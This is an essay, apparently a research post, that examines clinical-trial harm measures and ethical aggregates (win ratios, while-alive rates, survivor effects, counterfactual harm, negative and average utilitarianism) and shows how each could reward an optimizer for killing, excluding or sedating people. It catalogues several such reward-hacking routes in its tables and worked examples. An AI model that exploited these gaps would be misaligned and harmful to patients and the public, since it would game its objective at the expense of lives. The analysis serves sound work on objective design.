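The win ratio does count deaths that follow a lesser event. PARTNER tested heart valves inserted through a catheter in patients who could not have surgery. Of its 144 deaths, 61 came after a readmission, and a first-event analysis would have missed them. The win ratio was 1.87, and most of the advantage came from longer survival. In TRILUMINATE, which tested a repair for a different valve, the win ratio of 1.48 came almost entirely from a quality-of-life questionnaire, and the patients who filled it in knew whether they had had the repair. Readers need to see the wins and losses for each outcome to tell these cases apart.

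Desirability of outcome ranking also compares patients in pairs, but first sums up each patient's whole experience in a single category. *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research* (Hamasaki, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale for antibiotic trials that runs from alive with no serious problems, through alive with one, two or three, to death. The result is the probability that a patient on one treatment does better than a patient on the other, counting each tie as half a win. In the heart attack example it is 50.4%, again slightly in the drug's favour.

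This kind of ranking can correct a misleading harm rate. *Ceftazidime-avibactam as monotherapy or in combination for targeted treatment* compares treating a drug-resistant infection in intensive care with one antibiotic alone and with that antibiotic plus other drugs. On the antibiotic alone, 2.6% of patients were alive with a relapse and 29.8% died. On the combination, 9.7% were alive with a relapse and 20.4% died. The antibiotic alone would look far better if only relapses were counted. The ranking slightly favoured the combination, but the difference was not significant.

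Ranking outcomes gives the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient does better than a randomly chosen untreated one, which is easy to misread as a patient's own chance of benefiting. Ortholand, Lee and Bind (2026), in *Longitudinal Outcomes Truncated by Death*, warn that one can favor treatment while the other favors no treatment. For example, three patients might score 1, 3 and 5 without treatment and 2, 4 and 0 with it, where higher is better and 0 is death. Two of the three benefit from treatment, but if each treated score is compared with each untreated score, the treated score is higher in only three of the nine pairs.

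### Whose weights, and for how long

People disagree about how many heart attacks should count as much as one death. According to Reed and Gouda, most trials that rank or weight outcomes have relied on small groups of clinicians, whose views may differ from their patients'. Researchers surveyed both patients and physicians for *A desirability of outcome ranking for adults with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia*. Patients gave more importance to uncomfortable symptoms that weren't life-threatening, and physicians gave more to traditional medical outcomes. Reed and Gouda also describe a survey of 1,028 people with an irregular heartbeat, in which different groups ranked nine medical events in much the same order of importance but gave them weights that varied by sex and race.

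An unweighted composite has the same problem, because it gives death a weight of one, equal to every other outcome. Hamasaki and colleagues recommend grading each outcome from 0 to 100 and showing where the verdict changes as the grades change. In the heart attack example, the verdict changes when a death counts as much as 1.67 heart attacks, so people who think a death is as bad as five heart attacks and people who think it is as bad as fifty can agree to reject the drug.

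That works well for a committee judging one drug, but not for an optimizer choosing among thousands of possible actions. If a death counts as ten heart attacks, the optimizer will take any action that prevents eleven heart attacks and causes one death. Some trade-off of this kind may be acceptable, since doctors and patients already accept a small risk of death from surgery that relieves pain. But the exact weight now matters, because the optimizer will search for actions whose benefits only just outweigh the deaths they cause.

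The length of follow-up can also decide the result. A one-week version of POISE would have recorded much of the protection against heart attacks but missed the difference in deaths, which began to appear around day 10. Reed and Gouda note that the leading treatment in a win ratio can change as follow-up gets longer. Researchers can reduce this problem by fixing the period in advance, making it long enough to include delayed deaths, and reporting results at several dates. An optimizer that can influence when people die may still delay deaths until after the period ends, however long it is.

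### Worse than death, and alive at any cost

All these scores normally rank death as the worst outcome. Ortholand and colleagues call this a strong assumption for chronic, fatal diseases. They study ALS, which gradually paralyses people and typically kills them within three to four years. They note that a patient may reasonably prefer a shorter life with less disability to a longer one with more.

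A scale could account for patients who would rather die by placing some states below death. But killing a person in one of those states would then improve the score, whether or not they wanted to die, and an optimizer would have a reason to classify people as being in such a state. Keeping death at the bottom avoids this danger but misrepresents patients who would rather die. It may be better to keep death at the bottom and exempt deaths that follow from a patient's informed refusal of treatment. Somebody independent would have to record the refusal, because an optimizer that gained from refusals could persuade people to refuse.

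Giving death absolute priority creates the opposite exploit, because preventing one death then outweighs any amount of other harm. Hamasaki and colleagues point out that a count of deaths does not distinguish a patient who survives in good health from one who survives on dialysis and a ventilator. Under absolute priority, a policy that left 19 people dead and 981 sedated on machines would rank above one that left 20 dead and 980 well at home. Optimizing for this ranking would favor refusing hospice care to the dying and confining healthy people to bed if that made them slightly less likely to die.

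Mass sedation would lose under the win ratio, because nearly all pairs would tie on death and the patients at home would win almost all of the tied pairs on other outcomes. The same property that lets heart attacks outweigh deaths also prevents a single death from outweighing everything else.

### Which scores make killing pay

The table assumes a fixed cohort, a count that includes deaths from every cause, and an optimizer that can't harm the control group to make its own patients look better.

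| Score | Can killing a patient improve it? | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Harm alone | Yes, if the patient would have been harmed | Any number of deaths |
| Death or first harm, equally weighted | No, but it costs nothing if the patient has been or would be harmed anyway | Nearly one death for each harm prevented |
| Repeated harms plus weighted deaths | Yes, if the patient's future harms outweigh a death | Deaths at the price the weight sets |
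| Days alive and out of hospital | No, but it costs nothing if the patient would never have gone home | Late deaths at a low price |
| Ventilator-free days | No, but it costs nothing if the patient would have scored zero | Deaths in exchange for faster recovery in others |
| Win ratio or outcome ranking | No | Deaths in exchange for enough lesser benefits |
| Absolute priority for death | No | Any suffering that prevents a death |

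Most of these scores remove the incentive to kill people to improve the statistic. But under all of them except absolute priority, a large enough benefit can still outweigh deaths that occur as a side effect. Giving deaths a heavier weight only raises the benefit required.

Counting death together with the harm doesn't cover people whom the optimizer excludes before the count begins, and a heavier penalty for death makes excluding them more attractive. Without risk adjustment, a surgeon who turns away a patient with a 15% risk of dying avoids 0.15 penalty points on average if a death counts as one point, and 3 points if it counts as twenty.

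## Measuring harm per time alive or among survivors

A composite endpoint requires a decision about how bad death is compared with the other harms. Many statisticians avoid that decision by measuring harm only while people are alive, or only among people who would survive whichever treatment they got. If one of these measures could leave out death without making a treatment look better for causing it, that would solve much of the problem with harm rates.

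### Outcomes that the dead don't have

Once a man has died, his quality of life is undefined, so researchers can't record a value for it, however long the follow-up. Statisticians call this truncation by death. Researchers counting heart attacks can still enter a zero for him.

von Felten, Vanetta and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs*, describe a trial with this problem. EpoRepair randomly assigned 121 very premature babies with bleeding in the brain to the hormone erythropoietin or a placebo, and its main outcome is the child's IQ at age five. Nineteen of the babies died before they were two. The researchers could predict an IQ for each of them from similar children who lived, but the result would describe a world in which no baby died. Comparing only the survivors would be risky too, because an interim check had found an imbalance in deaths.

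### Five strategies in the international guideline

Drug regulators expect researchers to settle such questions before a trial starts. The International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug rules across countries, finalised its guideline ICH E9(R1) in 2019, and the American version is the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). Under the guideline, researchers must state their estimand, the exact quantity the trial sets out to estimate, by specifying the treatments, the population, the outcome for each patient, the summary that compares the groups, and how they will handle intercurrent events. These are events after the start of treatment that change what a measurement means or whether it exists, and death is the most drastic of them. The guideline describes five strategies for handling them.

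| Strategy | What researchers do | What happens with death |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the later measurement regardless of the event | Generally impossible, because there is no later measurement |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome as if the event had not occurred | The result describes a world without those deaths |
| Composite variable | Make the event part of the outcome | Death gets a value of its own |
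| While on treatment | Use only what happened before the event | The outcome covers only time alive |
| Principal stratum | Study people defined by whether the event would happen to them | The population is usually those who would survive either treatment |

The last two strategies don't require researchers to assign a value to death. Under the guideline, researchers who measure outcomes while patients are alive should usually also report when patients died, and those who study a principal stratum should report its size if they can. Fleming (2025) regrets that, under the guideline's influence, many researchers have proposed hypothetical, while-on-treatment or principal stratum analyses for their trials' primary endpoints. All three analyses depend on what happens to patients after randomisation, which the treatment can change.

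### Harm per year alive

The while-alive rate is the expected number of harms up to a fixed date, divided by the expected time alive up to that date. If a group of patients averages 2 hospital stays and 4 years of life over a five-year trial, its while-alive rate is 0.5 stays per year.

A second version averages the patients' individual rates. Suppose one patient lives 4 years and has 4 hospital stays, and another lives half a year and has 2. The first version divides total stays by total time, which gives 6/4.5, or about 1.3 per year. The second averages the patients' own rates of 1 and 4 per year, which gives 2.5. The results differ because the first version gives more weight to patients who live longer, while the second weights all patients equally.

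Fang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Doubly Robust Estimation of While-Alive Estimands in Individually-Randomized and Cluster-Randomized Trials*, prefer the first version for measuring the burden on a whole population. They write that dividing by survival time "avoids rewarding a treatment merely for shortening survival". This is true if everyone suffers harm at the same constant rate. At 0.3 harms a year, a group that lives 1,000 years in total has 300 expected harms and a group that lives 500 years has 150, so the while-alive rate is 0.3 for both, however many people die.

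It is false when people differ in risk. In the example of 100 frail and 900 robust people, removing the frail at mid-year lowered the rate per year lived from 0.29 to 0.20. In general, killing a person lowers the while-alive rate whenever that person would have suffered more harms per remaining year of life than the group's current rate. Fang and colleagues could reply that removing the frail changes who is alive as well as shortening survival, but most real causes of death do the same, because few kill the frail and the robust equally often.

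The claim can fail even when everyone has the same risk, if that risk changes over time. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events*, simulated trials in which patients started with 2 events a year and the rate rose by about 65% every 1.2 years. At those rates, people who live for five years average 5.3 events a year, compared with 2 for people who die after 1.2 years. When a simulated treatment halved the death hazard but had no effect on events, the while-alive results still differed substantially between the two groups. Another treatment prevented a quarter of events and cut the death hazard by 80%, but its advantage on this measure disappeared at about year four because its patients were surviving into the years when events were more frequent.

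If most harms occur early, as with complications after surgery, the bias is reversed. A treatment that keeps people alive then looks safer than it is, because the extra years add time alive but few harms. A familiar objection to hazards is that the survivors in the two groups differ. *Causal inference for the expected number of recurrent events* (2023) also applies this objection to rates of repeated events.

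Fang and colleagues applied their method to two completed trials, but neither tests it well because survival hardly differed between the groups. In HF-ACTION, a trial of exercise for people with heart failure, the estimated rate over four years was 0.526 hospital stays per year alive with exercise and 0.551 without. The confidence interval for the difference included zero. Patients in the exercise group averaged 1.865 stays, compared with 1.930 in the other group, and lived 3.549 of the four years, compared with 3.504. About three-quarters of the small difference in rates came from fewer stays and the rest from longer survival. In STRIDE, which tested a programme to prevent falls in older people, participants in both groups lived an average of 2.929 of the three years. Fang and colleagues recommend reporting both the average number of events and the average time alive, which lets readers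 check how much each contributes to a difference in rates.

### Averaging each person's own rate

The second version of the while-alive rate does better in the frail and robust example. A frail person who dies at mid-year has suffered 1 harm on average in half a year, which is still a rate of 2 a year, and that rate still has a weight of one-thousandth in the average. Killing all the frail at mid-year therefore leaves the expected average at 0.29.

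But this version rewards a different kind of killing. Someone who has gone six months without a harm has a rate of zero, which could rise if she lives but will stay at zero if she dies now. The table assumes that harms occur at random, at a constant rate for each person.

| What happens | Total harms divided by total years alive | Average of each person's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 | 0.29 |
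| All the frail killed at mid-year | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Frail people still unharmed at mid-year killed then | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Everyone still unharmed at mid-year killed then | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Treatment halves the harms of the frail | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In the fourth row, about 893 of the 1,000 people are dead, and the average of personal rates has improved by more than a quarter. The first version of the rate gets worse, because most of the dead are robust people whose safe months no longer count. An optimizer scored on either version could improve its score by killing people, but which people would depend on the version.

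One way to fix this is to count deaths as harms. *While-alive regression analysis of composite survival endpoints* (2025) uses a version of the rate that adds a chosen weight to the numerator for each death. In the example, killing the frail on the first day gives a rate of (90 + 100w)/900, where w is the weight of a death. This is below 0.29 unless a death counts for at least 1.71 harms, or 17.1 if the measure covers ten years. Choosing the weight requires deciding how many harms a death counts for, which the while-alive rate was meant to avoid.

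### People who would survive either treatment

The survivor average causal effect is the effect of a treatment among people who would be alive at a given date whether or not they received it. It relies on dividing patients into four types, which Ortholand and colleagues call always-survivors, protected, harmed and never-survivors. The table shows an invented group of 100 people in which the treatment does not change the quality of life of anyone who survives.

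| Type | With treatment | Without treatment | People | Quality of life if alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivor | Lives | Lives | 70 | 60 |
| Protected | Lives | Dies | 5 | 30 |
| Harmed | Dies | Lives | 15 | 40 |
| Never-survivor | Dies | Dies | 10 | None |

If all 100 people are treated, 75 survive, with an average quality of life of 58. If nobody is treated, 85 survive, with an average of 56.5. Comparing survivors would suggest that the treatment improves quality of life, but its only effect is that it kills more people than it saves. The survivor average causal effect is correctly zero, because it uses only the 70 always-survivors, whose average is 60 with or without treatment.

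That is an improvement for a researcher who wants to know how a treatment changes quality of life. But it is seriously flawed as an objective for an optimizer, because the 15 people the treatment kills don't affect the score, and neither would 30 more like them.

An optimizer could even raise the score by killing people. Suppose a treatment improves quality of life by 10 points for 35 of the 70 always-survivors and worsens it by 10 points for the other 35, so the average effect is zero. If the optimizer changed the treatment so that it killed the second 35, they would move from the always-survivor group to the harmed group, because they would now survive only without the treatment. The average effect among the remaining always-survivors would be a gain of 10 points.

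Nobody can check which patients are always-survivors, because each patient is either treated or not. A treated patient who is alive may be an always-survivor or a protected patient, who would have died without the treatment. In the example, a trial would show that 75% survive with treatment and 85% without, which is compatible with any share of always-survivors from 60% to 75%.

To narrow this down, researchers usually need assumptions that no data can confirm. In *Causal Inference for All*, Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026) assume for some of their estimates that nobody dies sooner on the new treatment than on the old one. This may be roughly right for a drug that clearly extends life, but it is unsuitable for an optimizer suspected of killing people to improve its score, because it assumes that no such killing happens.

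Von Felten and colleagues make a good case for measuring the survivor effect in trials of premature babies, since doctors can't prevent all the deaths and most of the babies who live would probably have lived on either treatment. They simulated trials of 500 babies under nine combinations of effects on survival and on cognitive development. They generated each baby's outcome under both treatments, so they knew which babies would have survived on either one. Their method for estimating the survivor effect had much less bias than a comparison of survivors, even when they left out one relevant characteristic of the babies. They consider some violation of the method's assumptions "almost certain" but often tolerable.

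Critics doubt that the effect among always-survivors is useful, even when the estimate is correct. A doctor choosing a treatment doesn't know which patients are always-survivors, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a recommendation based on that group could harm everyone outside it. The group also tends to be healthier than other patients, and it shrinks over time, so the effects at three months and at one year apply to different groups of people.

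### Splitting a treatment into two parts

Separable effects are meant to keep survival fixed without picking out a hidden group of survivors. To define them, researchers imagine splitting the treatment into two components, one that acts on survival and one that acts on the outcome of interest. The estrogen diethylstilbestrol, for example, might be split into its action on the tumour and its damage to the heart.

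In principle, researchers could then run a trial with four groups, giving them both components, neither, or each one alone. To measure the effect on the outcome, they would compare two groups that differ only in the outcome component. Since that component doesn't affect survival, deaths would be equally common in both groups. A chemist might one day make a drug that treats the tumour without harming the heart, so this effect is less far-fetched than the direct effect, which requires a world where nobody dies of other causes.

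An action that only killed people would have no outcome component, so it would score zero. Researchers have to choose whether to hold the survival component at its treated or untreated setting. With the treated setting, an optimizer could still influence who is alive to be compared, and could favour people for whom the outcome component works well. With the untreated setting, it has no such influence, and killing neither raises nor lowers its score.

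The weakness of this approach is that some treatments can't be divided into components. Suppose a sedative prevents falls by keeping frail people in bed, and the bed rest kills some of them. No version of the drug could have one effect without the other. Martinussen, Holst and colleagues (2026) object in *A Joint QoL—Survival Framework with Debiased Estimation under Truncation by Death* that such imagined treatments can be hard to justify in practice and are a shaky basis for clinical decisions. Even when a division makes sense, researchers who have run only an ordinary trial must use it to estimate the results of the four-group trial, which requires records of whatever affects both survival and the outcome.

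### The time a patient would have had anyway

Zhao and colleagues propose dividing each patient's time instead of dividing the patients or the treatment. Suppose a man would live for six months on one drug and twelve on another. He would be alive for the first six months on either drug, and they call this the guaranteed survival period. They compare his quality of life on the two drugs during that period, and report separately on his quality of life in the six extra months on the second drug. The first comparison includes every patient for as long as they would be alive on either drug.

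Unlike the while-alive rate, this measure gives no credit for killing a frail person. If somebody kills her at mid-year, her comparison covers only the first half of the year, when she suffers the same harms whether or not she is later killed, so the difference is zero. The measure does give credit for a treatment that halves her harms.

It can still reward killing. Suppose a drug prevents harms in the first month but causes many more later. Killing patients at the end of that month ends the comparison before the later harms occur, so the drug looks better. Zhao and colleagues mention a related difficulty when researchers compare patients at the end of the guaranteed period. Researchers then judge the drug on which a patient would die sooner just before his death, when he may already be deteriorating, but judge the other drug earlier in his decline.

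The separate report on extra survival adds up outcomes during the time a treatment adds and subtracts outcomes during the time it takes away. If the outcome is quality of life on a scale that starts at zero, a treatment that kills someone early loses the points that person's remaining life would have added. If the outcome is a count of harms, the same subtraction lowers the total, which looks like an improvement. So the total is safe to use as a score only when higher outcomes are better and being alive never counts as less than zero.

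### A reanalysis of a prostate cancer trial

Zhao and colleagues tried their measures on data from 487 men with advanced prostate cancer. The trial had compared docetaxel plus estramustine with an older combination, mitoxantrone plus prednisone. Men on docetaxel lived longer but had more severe side effects, including heart problems and fevers. Men in both groups rated their quality of life from 0 to 100 at the start and after three months, six months and a year. The table shows how many points higher quality of life was on docetaxel.

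| Measure | Estimated advantage of docetaxel | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Last score while alive | 0.9 | −4.2 to 6.3 |
| Always-survivors at one year | 6.0 | −4.4 to 10.4 |
| Last score in the guaranteed survival period | 4.3 | −3.2 to 9.1 |
| Average over the guaranteed survival period | 1.5 | −2.4 to 3.6 |
| Separable effect, last score | 0.7 | −3.9 to 6.0 |
| Separable effect, average | −0.7 | −3.2 to 1.4 |

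Doctors often treat 5 points as the smallest difference that matters to patients. By that standard, the estimates range from no meaningful benefit to a worthwhile one, although all come from the same men. But every interval includes zero, and the intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the differences between the estimates. The trial illustrates that the measures estimate different things, but it gives little evidence about which drug left men feeling better.

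Some of the gaps are in the expected direction. Docetaxel kept some men alive into a later and probably worse stage of the disease, which lowers the last score while alive but doesn't affect the guaranteed period. The separable effect is smaller than the guaranteed-survival effect, perhaps because it leaves out any quality-of-life benefit from slowing the cancer.

Docetaxel added an estimated 0.05 years of life during the first year, or about 18 days per man. Zhao and colleagues measured quality of life in that extra time in two ways. It was a loss of 0.62 point-years when compared with how the men had felt at the start of the trial, and a gain of 1.60 on the original scale of 0 to 100. Both figures are very uncertain, but that uncertainty doesn't explain the change of sign. Scoring people against their starting health counts extra weeks of life as a loss if they feel worse than they did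 at the start. An optimizer scored that way would have a reason not to prolong the lives of people in decline, which includes most people with a fatal disease.

### One number or two

Martinussen and colleagues argue that no single number can sum up a treatment's effect on survival and quality of life without strong assumptions. They suggest reporting both the probability of being alive at a chosen date and the probability of being alive then with a quality of life above a chosen level. If quality of life is rated only as good or poor, this divides patients into three groups: alive and well, alive and unwell, and dead. A treatment can improve survival and still reduce the number of people who are alive and well, so readers need both figures.

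Others have reached similar conclusions. Ortholand and colleagues recommend pairing the survivor average causal effect with average survival time up to a fixed date, so that the second measure counts the people the first leaves out. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of medical treatments, told European regulators in its *Comments on 'Draft qualification opinion of clinically interpretable treatment effect measures'* (2019) that effects on repeated events such as hospital stays should not be interpreted independently of deaths.

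Huang and colleagues take the opposite view, at least for testing. They developed a single test of whether a treatment changes the rate of repeated events, using separable effects to set aside its influence on survival. They wanted to use it to find out whether one kind of mechanical heart pump causes more bleeding than another in patients who would live equally long. A single answer is reasonable for that narrow question, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a pump, because patients also care about survival.

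Reporting survival and health as two separate numbers works well when a person can think about them. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, plan A leaves 900 alive, 600 of them well, and plan B leaves 850 alive, 700 of them well. A doctor can explain this to a patient, who may prefer either plan. A committee can debate the choice, ask who the 50 extra people who die under plan B are, or look for a third plan.

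An optimizer has to rank the plans, but the two numbers alone can only rule out plans that are worse on one count and no better on the other. To rank the rest, somebody must decide how much a life in poor health is worth compared with a healthy one. If it is worth more than two-thirds as much, plan A ranks higher, and otherwise plan B does. If programmers don't choose a value, the rule the optimizer uses to pick between the plans will still imply one.

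The obvious shortcut, maximising the number of people who are alive and well, carries no penalty for killing patients who will never be well. The same is true of days alive and out of hospital. If these patients' care uses money or beds that could make someone else well, killing them improves the score.

A safer rule is to improve quality of life subject to a limit on deaths. With a limit of 100 deaths, this rule would reject plan B and any scheme that raised the average only by killing the frail. But a limit on total deaths doesn't protect any particular patient. An optimizer could save 20 robust people and let 20 frail people die, which would raise average quality of life among survivors without changing the number of deaths.

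## Totals, averages and harm to a particular person

Replacing a harm rate with a total doesn't remove the reward for killing. Suppose a government pays a health service for keeping down the total number of harms in a year. The service can't improve its score by changing the denominator, because a total has none. But in the group of 100 frail and 900 robust people, killing everyone on the first day still cuts the total from 290 harms to zero, unless those deaths count as harms.

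### The empty world

The argument that an empty world scores best has four premises:

1. Only harms affect the score, so nothing good in a person's life can improve it.
2. Dead people, and people who never exist, suffer no harm.
3. If people go on living, some of them will suffer harm.
4. Somebody can end everyone's life while causing less harm than would otherwise occur.

If all four are true, ending everyone's life gives a better score than letting people live.

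One can reject the fourth premise by counting each death as a harm, as a composite endpoint does. This works in a trial with a fixed cohort and an end date, but not for a total with no end date, because everyone alive today will die eventually. Killing them all now would lower the total, since it would bring those deaths forward without adding any, spare the victims every other harm, and prevent the deaths of all the descendants they would have had. To avoid this, the score has to get worse the more life a person loses, but that gives value to continued life, which means rejecting the first premise.

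### Negative utilitarianism and its rivals

The example of the ruler with the painless doomsday weapon comes from R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism*, a reply to Karl Popper, who had proposed the principle of minimising suffering. According to Knutsson's *The world destruction argument* (2019), Ingemar Hedenius had already published this objection to his own moral theory in Swedish in 1955.

The same reasoning supports killing people one at a time. Smart pointed out that the toothache and illness a man would otherwise suffer usually far outweigh the brief pain of being stabbed, so on Popper's principle the murderer benefits him. Widespread murder might make society chaotic and therefore miserable, but the state could prevent that by licensing murders.

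Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and either principle might stop the ruler. Smart answered that tyranny is wrong because it leads to misery in the long run, and that destroying the world would leave nobody to suffer that misery. If an optimizer respects ordinary moral rules only because breaking them causes suffering later, it has no reason to respect them when breaking them would leave nobody to suffer.

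In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises negative utilitarianism by basing value on needs, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. This could work if people need to go on living, since killing them would frustrate that need, but it would do so by giving value to continued life.

Knutsson replies to Smart that rival theories have the same problem. Traditional utilitarianism adds up well-being and subtracts suffering. Suppose someone could painlessly kill eight billion people whose remaining lives are worth 50 units each, and replace them with eight billion new beings whose lives are worth 51. The total rises by eight billion units, so traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing should be done. Knutsson finds this harder to accept than killing to prevent suffering, which at least resembles putting down an injured animal or shooting an attacker.

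That comparison is partly a matter of taste, and Knutsson also believes that positive well-being doesn't exist, which few people would accept. But the narrower point is sound. Adding happiness to the score makes an empty world unattractive if lives are good on balance, but it also gives an optimizer a reason to replace existing people with ones who score better. The optimizer can also raise the total by adding people. The survey *Population Ethics* explains the "repugnant conclusion", that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living has a higher total.

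Knutsson doubts that killing everyone would often minimise suffering in practice, because more wild animals might suffer if only humans died, and sentient life might evolve again if all animals died. These doubts are reasonable for a theory that covers all suffering, but they don't apply to an optimizer scored only on harm to humans.

### Killing people who are below average

Average utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise average happiness instead of the total. Thomas Hurka's *Average Utilitarianisms* distinguishes a version that averages over the people alive at each moment from one that averages over all the lives in human history. The momentary version requires killing anyone who is below average, even someone with a very happy life. The other version doesn't, because killing a happy man reduces the happiness in his life, but that life still counts in the average.

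Suppose Ada and Ben are born on the same day and will both live to 80. Each year, Ada has 10 units of happiness and suffers one harm. Ben has 20 units of happiness a year and suffers one harm every two years.

| Measure | Both live to 80 | Someone kills Ada at 40 | Ada is never born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly happiness per living person, after age 40 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Happiness per life lived | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
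| Total happiness | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Harms per life lived | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Total harms | 120 | 80 | 40 |

Averaging over whole lives works like a fixed cohort, since Ada stays in the denominator after her death. But it protects her only if the score includes happiness. If the score counts only harms, killing her lowers it from 60 to 40 per life lived, even with this denominator. Averaging over lives also doesn't protect people who don't yet exist. Preventing Ada's birth raises average happiness to 1,600, although her life would have been good.

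Averaging welfare over everyone who ever lived also faces the "Egyptology" objection that whether a couple should have a child would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. One proposed remedy is to average within each generation and add up the averages. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears object in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that this can rank an outcome as better even though the same people exist and every one of them is worse off. For example, two people in one generation with welfare of 10 and 2 have an average of 6. If they were born in different generations, with welfare of 9 and 1, each would be worse off, but the averages would add up to 10. An optimizer scored on the sum of subgroup averages could exploit this by changing who belongs to which group.

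### Comparing each person with what would have happened

In a total or an average, a gain to one person can cancel a loss to another, even if the person who gains exists only because somebody killed the other. Counterfactual harm avoids this by comparing each person only with herself, so that an action harms her if she would have been better off under some other action. This is close to the test that separates prevention from removal, which is whether people who leave a harm statistic are better off than if they had stayed.

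Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this idea into a formula. They start with a causal model, a set of equations specifying how a person's outcome depends on the action and on background facts such as her genes. They also choose a default action for comparison. The harm is then the expected value of

max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

where U(actual) is how well off the person is, and U(default) is how well off she would have been under the default action. The expectation is over what might have happened to her, given what did happen. Benefit is the same formula with the two terms swapped, so expected benefit minus expected harm equals the ordinary difference in expected utility.

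The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but treatment 1 kills no one. Half of the people killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without it, so compared with no treatment, treatment 2 harms 10% of patients and treatment 1 harms none.

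An objective is "factual" if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that every factual objective can go wrong in some environment, provided the person's preferences depend at least partly on outcomes and there are at least two alternatives to the default action. For example, a designer could deduct points for choosing treatment 2. If conditions then changed so that treatment 1 became the one that killed a fifth of patients and treatment 2 became harmless, the recovery rates would stay the same, but the deduction would push the system toward treatment 1. Retraining on new data wouldn't help, because the flaw is in the objective. The theorem doesn't establish how often such changes happen, so a factual objective might still work well for years in a stable setting.

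They also show that ordinary caution is no substitute. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment, add a guaranteed $10 to whatever she earns, or cancel the investment and give her $80. An assistant penalised for variable returns never chooses to add the $10, however large the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats market fluctuations as something it caused.

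Their drug example uses a model, fitted to randomised trials, that predicts how much a patient's symptoms will improve at each dose of the antipsychotic aripiprazole. The best dose for average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and a heavy penalty for harm lowered it to 17.3 mg. Reducing the dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing average improvement by only 2%. The 90% is predicted by the model, since no trial gives the same patient two doses at the same moment. "Harm" here means only that symptoms are worse than they would have been with no drug, so it leaves out side effects, and the model doesn't include deaths.

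### When killing counts as harm

A frail woman will have two bad falls this year if she lives. If each fall does one unit of harm and a year of life is otherwise worth 10 units, her year is worth 8, and killing her on the first day does her 8 units of harm. Killing all 100 frail people like her in the group and halving their falls with a treatment would both lower the harm rate, but the killing would do 800 units of harm and the treatment would bring 100 units of benefit.

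To produce this result, a measure of counterfactual harm must include a value for continued life, just as a composite endpoint must include a weight for death. If a year of life is worth nothing, living through the year with two falls scores −2 and dying scores 0, so killing the woman counts as a benefit of 2. It stops counting as a benefit only when a year of life is worth at least as much as avoiding two falls.

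Penalising harm doesn't necessarily prevent a system from killing one person to help others. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and save five patients with his organs. If the default is that everyone's health continues on its present course, taking the organs harms Billy and leaving him alone harms nobody. A system that only minimised harm would leave him alone. But Richens and colleagues recommend maximising utility minus λ times harm, where λ sets how strongly the system avoids harm. If each life is worth one unit, killing Billy gains 4 units of utility and incurs a penalty of λ, so the system is sure to spare him only if λ is above 4. With 50 patients to save, λ would have to be above 49.

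*Quantifying Harm* also proposes a penalty for policies that concentrate harm on particular groups, which designers must list in advance. If the penalty is large enough, any policy that spares those groups is preferable to one that doesn't. Listing frail people as a group would protect them from an optimizer that lets them die to save the same number of robust people.

### The choice of comparison

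*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, defines harm differently. An action harms someone if the person ends up below a default level of well-being and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. The default depends on what people are entitled to expect. Leaving no tip harms an American waiter, who relies on tips, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects a tip.

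The table applies both definitions to the two treatments. The last column uses recovery as the default. Four of the harm figures are published (0% and 10% in the third column, 16% and 20% in the last), and the others follow from the same assumptions.

| Action | Recovery rate | Harm compared with no treatment | Harm compared with treatment 1 | Harm on Beckers and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
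| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 30% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 16% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, even though half the patients die. This is a serious problem for a system that only minimises harm, but less serious for one that also gives weight to recovery. With a penalty of λ for harm, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the second system chooses treatment 2 if λ is below 3.

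In an appendix to *Counterfactual harm*, Richens and colleagues reply that the default is an input, chosen to suit the question. If guidelines require treatment 1, then withholding it does harm 30% of patients. They also criticise the rival definition for counting treatment 1 as harmful, although it leaves no patient worse off than going untreated. Their definition fits how doctors usually talk about drugs. But letting the party being scored choose the default is dangerous. A clinic that turned away frail patients could pick "not admitted" as the default and report no harm.

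Whether an action harms someone also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes that Bob, the driver, needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If the only alternative was the collision, hitting the fence left Bob with a much less serious injury. But Bob believes he could have swerved in time if the car had alerted him, an option the manufacturer left out of the model.

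### People who would have died anyway

Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died either way, so by a simple counterfactual comparison, the drone did them no harm. Beckers and colleagues consider this the wrong answer. In their definition, an action can cause a death even if something else would have caused it a moment later. To test for this, they hold some of the actual facts fixed. The rebels didn't kill anyone, and if we hold that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived had the drone not bombed them.

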